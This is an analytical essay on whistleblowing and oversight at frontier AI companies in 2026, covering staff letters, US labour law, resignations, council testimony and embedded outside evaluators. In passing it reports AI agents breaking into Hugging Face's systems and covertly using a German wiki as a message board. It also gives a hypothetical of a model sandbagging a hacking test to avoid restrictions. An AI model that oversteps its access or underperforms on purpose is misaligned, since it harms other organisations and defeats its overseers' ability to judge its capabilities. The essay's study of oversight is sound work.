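Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He supported some kind of whistleblower protection but wrote that disclosing a frontier developer's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", however good the motive. In his view, the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary.

He also wrote that company leaders had let staff talk publicly about AI causing human extinction on the condition that they not share confidential information. He worried that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that condition, product teams would trust them less and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower request that covered only discussing risks without disclosing confidential information.

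Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a safety researcher can object without losing access, but objecting in a meeting threatens a company much less than publishing its secrets does. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, replied with the stronger argument that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments, and that an employee who sees it break one may have nobody to tell but the company.

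Achiam is right that employees should not disclose a jailbreak that still works or a test result that could serve as instructions for a weapon. But his narrower rule fails for confidential facts that are harmless to disclose. OpenAI employees reportedly knew for weeks that the company's agents were using a German wiki as a message board. Achiam's rule would have required them to keep quiet, even though telling the wiki's operators would not have helped anyone steal or misuse a model.

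Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. He argued that in a true emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, though companies should at least agree not to sue or blacklist her. This would deter careless leaks, but it works only if an employee is willing to give up her career, and those with the best evidence may not be willing to.

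### The pacing letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to the letter that NPR describes, the term "pacing" was coined by Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

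The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It had 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also issued a statement supporting it, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

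The pacing letter is weaker evidence than the Right to Warn letter on whether staff can safely criticise their employers, because an engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. The pacing letter contained no new disclosures of incidents. It was newsworthy because of the number and seniority of the people who thought a slowdown might be needed.

Management can reject an employee appeal even when many employees support it. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway.

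### What Section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 may protect people who sign a joint letter. It gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. If a company fires someone for this, she has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay but can't fine it.

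An employee who complains alone is usually unprotected unless she speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her. The act also excludes independent contractors, managers who set company policy, and supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. A senior researcher who directs four engineers may be a supervisor without realising it, whatever her job title.

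The action must also concern the employees' interests as employees. The case for this is good for the Right to Warn letter, which dealt with exit agreements, equity and retaliation, but weaker for the pacing letter. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers may appeal to lawmakers and the public to improve their working conditions, but added that some causes are too remote from those conditions to be protected. A court might well decide that the speed of AI development is one of them.

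Warnings about a product are riskier still. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it, and the court considered the attack disloyal.

Public criticism of a company's product can lose legal protection even when it mentions working conditions. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota put up posters suggesting that customers might get a sandwich made by someone ill, because staff had no paid sick leave. The company fired six of them. The National Labor Relations Board ruled for the workers, but a federal appeals court reversed the main part of its decision in 2017, holding that the posters were a disloyal attack on the product.

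AI staff who want this protection should therefore write about their own working conditions as well as the model. "This model is dangerous" is a complaint about a product, but adding "We get two days to test each release, and people who ask for more lose their projects" makes it a complaint about working conditions too. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might protect an engineer who campaigns for an AI bill. It is unclear how far that law would protect her if she publicly criticized her own company's models.

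### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He described what people in the industry believed and what he expected AI to be able to do in the future, which did not require revealing how anyone trains a model.

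paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation statement by Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. On the common vesting schedule, he would have had no vested equity for the company to threaten.

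The replies from Coxon's colleagues may have mattered more than his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These replies made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, though they are evidence of what insiders believe, not proof that those beliefs are right.

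Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. But a senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a way to make AI products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Days later, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down.

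David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work as carefully as nuclear power plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

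OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Nobody has reported a link between Robinson's resignation and the dismissal of the three researchers, which came two days before his essay appeared. It is hard to identify any change that resulted from the essay alone.

Robinson could base his argument on an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. His essay is still useful to outsiders because he knew how the company prepared its safety reports. Someone whose main evidence was an incident the company had kept secret could not have done the same.

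### Testifying

On October 5, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York City Council. Coxon testified voluntarily, and the other two were subpoenaed. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). This claim was more useful to lawmakers than his prediction that humanity would probably lose control of AI, because they can ask a company how it reviews code.

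Turner said he tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. He had already told this story in a July essay, so by the time he testified, he knew how the company had reacted.

A hearing lets lawmakers question both sides. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that they took safety seriously, but they could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Musk's SpaceXAI sent no one despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court. The council was considering ten AI bills. It has far less power over AI developers than Congress does, so the hearing may mainly have put the companies' answers on the record.

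Current employees can testify too, and New York's section 740 protects them if a public body, including an elected local council, is investigating a danger the law covers. Such a witness doesn't have to notify her employer first, unlike someone who volunteers a report. California's section 1102.5 protects testimony only if it concerns suspected breaches of law.

A witness who testifies under subpoena has a stronger defense against a claim that she broke her NDA, since contracts usually allow disclosures that the law compels. The subpoena doesn't oblige her to volunteer a training method in a public session, and her lawyer can ask beforehand for a private session on confidential matters. Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*), but anyone who accepts should ask who will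 see her name and whether the council could be forced to release it.

### Reporters and outside safety groups

Press coverage has produced the fastest results. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within about a week of Vox's first report, and it told the public about the German wiki only after Reuters broke the story. In both cases, reporters had specific facts or documents, the kind of information a company is most likely to call confidential.

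A reporter's promise of anonymity only partly protects a source. California law generally lets reporters refuse to name their sources, but it doesn't stop a company from checking which employees opened a leaked file. An employee can reduce this risk by pointing a reporter to public evidence, such as a change in the wording of a safety framework, and letting the reporter ask the company about it.

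An outside safety group is better able to judge a technical claim and less likely to publish it. But as the three dismissed researchers found, even an employee whose job includes talking to such a group can be fired for how he does it. Before a conversation, an employee should get written permission that names the group, the subjects and the kinds of documents she may share. If her manager agrees only verbally, she can confirm what he said in a short email to him.

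An outside group that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to press an employee's warning hard. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that AI companies can discourage criticism informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or by enforcing confidentiality more strictly against them.

### Leave or stay?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. An employee who leaves stops helping to build systems she considers dangerous, and the company can no longer use her presence to reassure customers and regulators. She can also criticise the company without fear of being fired. If enough skilled people left, development might slow.

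One argument for staying is that a company that loses a careful evaluator will probably hire another, who may be less careful or less willing to object. An employee who stays also sees results that former employees don't, and can sometimes stop a bad launch. Hubinger agreed with Coxon publicly and stayed, and Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two other signatories, later joined a different developer.

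A mass departure would also weaken SB 53, because the people who remain may see the same danger without being covered employees.

People who resign can't count on an audience either. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, one of them with a footnoted two-page letter. None of these exits seems to have had nearly as much effect as Coxon's. He was little known before he resigned, as Izaguirre (2026) noted in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, but he resigned after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, when people were ready to listen.

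Staying makes much more sense for an employee who can still change decisions than for one whose objections the company records and ignores. People easily get used to being ignored, so an employee could write down in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that goes ahead after a failed test. She should also see a lawyer before resigning, because someone who quits generally can't sue over losing her job unless her employer made conditions so bad that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave.

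### Getting advice without revealing secrets

An independent lawyer is usually the best first contact, because what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is normally privileged. But federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with a lawyer covers only suspected violations of law, so an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law should first describe it in general terms and ask what else she may share.

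AIWI runs a Contact Hub that connects AI staff with specialised non-profits and lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants towards whistleblowers' legal defence. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn group for free. Hilton recommended the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people considering speaking out. Psst.org also helps tech whistleblowers.

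AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion for technical questions. An employee submits a question anonymously through a secure platform, and she and AIWI choose independent experts to answer it. The experts don't learn who she is, and she is not supposed to include confidential information.

Suppose a researcher sees a model score 80% on a test of hacking skills, but only 30% when told that a high score would delay its release. Without naming the company, model or test, or giving the scores, she could ask outside experts, "If a model does much worse when success would lead to restrictions, what innocent explanations should a tester rule out?" They might suggest that the longer instructions confused the model, and that she repeat the test with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the score recovers, she has better evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose.

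If an employee asks outside experts only a general question, they can't tell her whether the particular model she is worried about is dangerous. Even a careful question can identify her employer if only one company uses the method she describes. She should have a lawyer read the question before she sends it, and she shouldn't write it on a work computer.

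## What personnel decisions cost a company, and how oversight responds

A company that fires a critic also takes risks. Its staff may leave, reporters and politicians may start asking questions, and investors or directors may lose confidence in its managers. The evidence is much better for some of these consequences than for others, though critics of AI companies tend to treat them all as certain.

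### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-documented case is from December 2020, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI. She and colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a departure date if Google refused them. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

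Almost 2,700 Google employees, about 2% of the parent company's workforce, signed a letter protesting Google's treatment of Gebru. An engineering director with 16 years at the company resigned over it, as did a software engineer. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who had publicly supported her, left the following spring. Two more members of the team left in 2022 for a research institute she had founded. An academic conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship, and at least one professor turned down a Google grant.

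Nine members of Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with questions about Timnit Gebru's departure, but the letter led to no legislation. Pichai apologised that her departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, but not for the decision itself. In February 2021, Google said it would change how it handled some departures and how it reviewed research papers. The same day, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Mitchell had used software to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

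Any financial cost is hard to find. Revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew by 41% in 2021. That year, an investment firm asked shareholders to support an independent review of Alphabet's whistleblower policies. The proposal failed, which was almost certain because the company's two founders control a majority of the votes. The dismissal mainly hurt Google's ethics research, which needed the trust of outside academics. It also did not suppress the paper, which became one of the best known in its field.

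### Which costs have evidence behind them

The evidence on morale and recruitment at AI developers is thin. Some people who left Google cited its treatment of Gebru as their reason. At OpenAI, the main evidence that the autumn dismissals frightened staff comes from the three researchers who were dismissed. They may well be right, since they know their former colleagues, but nobody has published a survey. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff over two years and Anthropic 80%. The difference could be because people leave companies that treat critics badly, but pay or faster promotion elsewhere could also explain it. Effects on recruitment are hard to measure because there is no record of people who decided not to apply.

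The evidence that press coverage can change a company's behaviour is stronger. In May 2024, OpenAI abandoned its restrictive exit agreements within about a week of the first report on them. Legislators wrote to the company only later, so their letters can't have caused the change. A group of senators asked about its employment practices that summer (Office of Sen. Schatz (2024)), and Grassley wrote on August 1. A week after that, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about its whistleblower protections to see "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). The episode may also have influenced legislation, since Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year.

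The SEC has announced no action over the agreements, and investors do not seem to have minded them. In October 2024, less than five months after the scandal, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, far higher than at the start of the year.

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found in *Whistle-Blowing* (2010) that companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public accusation by an employee. The steepest falls followed claims that a company had manipulated its earnings, which affect a share's value directly, so the study gives little reason to expect a similar fall after a company fires a safety researcher.

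### The reaction to OpenAI's autumn dismissals

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, reacted within days to the news that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. He wrote, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to demand transparency, Nolan reported.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to ask OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. No reply appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI doesn't have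 to reply, because individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer; only a committee with subpoena power can.

Constantin also writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI's public statements did not mention this. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

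Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A leaker would use them, but so do many people who work in security and don't want to keep old chats. They also make the dispute harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what the deleted messages contained. A company could avoid this by requiring staff to talk to outside groups through an approved channel that keeps records.

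Korbak and colleagues addressed their own letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators, according to NPR. None of the three bodies seems to have replied publicly.

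### The critics' case and the company's

In *The White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, signed in late September, AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI fired the researchers two days after its president signed. It argues that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch founded AIWI and so is not a neutral source.

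The contradiction is less sharp than the three authors make it sound. A company can invite evaluators in and still want to decide which documents they get, just as a company under audit doesn't let every accountant choose what to hand over. But the authors are right that if the company alone decides what evaluators see, and can fire employees who would have shown them more, the public learns only what the company is willing to reveal.

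OpenAI says it can't do its work without "a high degree of trust", the Associated Press reported. This defence deserves more sympathy than it got, because Joshua Achiam had warned in 2024 that product teams would shut out safety researchers who might disclose secrets. But OpenAI has not shown publicly that anyone betrayed that trust, and its staff can't tell which conversations would count as a betrayal. If they only learn what the rule forbids when someone is fired for breaking it, they will avoid plenty of harmless conversations too.

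### Inquiries into the agents

Several official inquiries into OpenAI began around the same time as the dismissals, but they concern the company's rogue agents rather than the dismissals. On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress had asked for the logs of the Hugging Face break-in, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI answered by pointing to a conference talk, a blog post and outside researchers' reports, all already public.

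News of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic broke on September 30, the day before the dismissals became public. California's attorney general issued his subpoena to OpenAI on October 1. Neither the investigation nor the subpoena can have been a reaction to press coverage of the dismissals.

One passage in Casar's October letter connects the two subjects. Citing The New York Times, it says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to the August letter did not mention this exchange. If the report is accurate, staff warnings are relevant to the inquiries into the agents, whatever the reason for the later dismissals, and investigators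 should ask for them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Employees take less risk if someone independent can find a danger without their help. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and said his company would do it too.

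Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four will work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

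Two of the four have described their terms in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks and safety practices, with access like an employee's | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, using a handful of models | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, in training, testing and internal use |
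| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models | Public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it | Transluce can disclose which access OpenAI refused and whether this affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits |

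OpenAI's programme is clearly the narrower one. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Two months later, Apollo accepted less access than that. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

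The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for employees' warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so the next serious danger may well come from a model the public has never heard of. If Transluce found such a danger, it could tell only the board's safety committee, which receives its findings unredacted.

Even Anthropic's broader arrangement leaves the public with little evidence to check. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have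 to take METR's word for much of the rest.

People disagree about whether they should. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they should not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has also acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right that METR has none of a bank supervisor's legal power. But a report from people with social ties to the company is far better than a report from the company itself, and METR did tell its readers how much Anthropic had removed.

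### May employees talk to them freely?

An embedded evaluator is only a partial substitute for an employee who speaks up, because the evaluator has to know where to look. In METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such interviews are useful, but they may miss a junior engineer on another team who has the most worrying information.

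No US statute clearly protects that engineer if she approaches the evaluator herself. An evaluator with a desk in the building is still a private outsider, so she can speak freely only if the company lets her. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include one on discussions with employees, but staff also need a rule of their own that they can understand without a lawyer. It could begin like this:

> Anyone who works here may talk to the evaluators listed below about safety, security and incidents, without asking or telling a manager. You may show them documents on the premises. You may not give them model weights, passwords or customer data.

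The rule should also bar the evaluator from revealing the employee's name to the company without her consent, and the company should promise not to try to find it out. That promise matters because Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI may be able to see who writes to them. An employee could avoid this by talking to them in person.

An employee will eventually misjudge what she may share with an evaluator. The rule should name a person who answers questions about doubtful cases in writing within two days, and it should say that a first mistake made in good faith leads to a warning. Deliberately sending a training method to an evaluator's private account would still be grounds for dismissal. The company should put the same terms in its contract with the evaluator, because the evaluator might otherwise have to report the conversation to the company.

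Such a rule would also give staff a way to reach the board. OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't let an employee take a safety concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. If she tells Transluce about a flaw in the tests it is reviewing, the unredacted report to that committee can describe the flaw without naming her. This works only for subjects within the evaluator's scope, so an engineer who learns that agents have broken into another company's servers would still need a different route.

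### What a board's safety committee can ask for

Directors usually hear about a dismissal from the executives who ordered it. A safety committee can ask for regular figures instead, preferably from someone who doesn't report to those executives:

- how many concerns staff raised, through which channel and on what subject
- what happened to each one, including whether the company changed anything
- how long each took to close
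- how many of the people who raised them left within a year, and how many of those the company dismissed
- how many comparable employees who raised no concern left or lost their jobs in the same period

The committee should ask for the median, average and longest times the company took to close a concern. If a company closes nine concerns in ten days each and a tenth in 300 days, the median is ten days and the average is 39. Only the longest time would show that one person waited most of a year, and her concern may have been the most important.

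If the number of reported concerns falls from 60 to 30, the company may have fixed its problems, or people may have stopped reporting them. An anonymous survey can help distinguish the two. Suppose 1,000 employees answer, and the share who say they would report a serious danger drops from 80% to 70% after a dismissal. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than about four points, so the committee would have good evidence of a chilling effect. Such a survey would have given OpenAI's board far more information about the autumn dismissals than either side's letters could.

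### Why the dismissal figure is hard to read

The number of people dismissed after raising a concern is usually too small to show much about retaliation, even though it looks like the most direct measure. Suppose 40 employees raise concerns in a year at a company that dismisses 2% of comparable staff annually. Without retaliation, the company would dismiss an average of 0.8 of the 40, and the chance of at least one dismissal would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. If retaliation doubled the risk to 4%, the average would be 1.6 dismissals.

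| Dismissals among the 40 in one year | Chance without retaliation | Chance if the risk doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 20% |
| One | 36% | 33% |
| Two | 14% | 26% |
| Three or more | 5% | 21% |

One dismissal is about equally likely at either company, so the committee can learn almost nothing from it. Three would be suspicious, but the retaliating company would dismiss that many people in only about one year in five. About as often, it would dismiss nobody, and its managers could truthfully tell the board that no one who raised a concern had lost their job.

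Collecting more data helps slowly. Over five years, with 200 people raising concerns, a committee could investigate if the company dismissed eight or more of them. An honest company would reach that number about 5% of the time. The retaliating company would reach it about 55% of the time, so the committee would miss almost half of such companies even after five years.

The comparison can also mislead. People who raise concerns may have more access than their colleagues and therefore more opportunities to break a rule. Some may raise a concern because they expect to be fired and want protection. On the other hand, a manager who knows that the committee counts dismissals within 12 months can wait until that period ends, or make the job so unpleasant that the employee resigns.

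With only two or three dismissals a year, the committee can read every file. A director could spend an afternoon on each, checking what the employee had reported, who made the decision and whether others had kept their jobs after doing the same thing. Reviewing cases before the dismissal would be better still. A company could require the committee's approval before it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an outside evaluator in the past year. It could suspend the person's access during the review, so that someone who really was stealing information would gain nothing from the delay.
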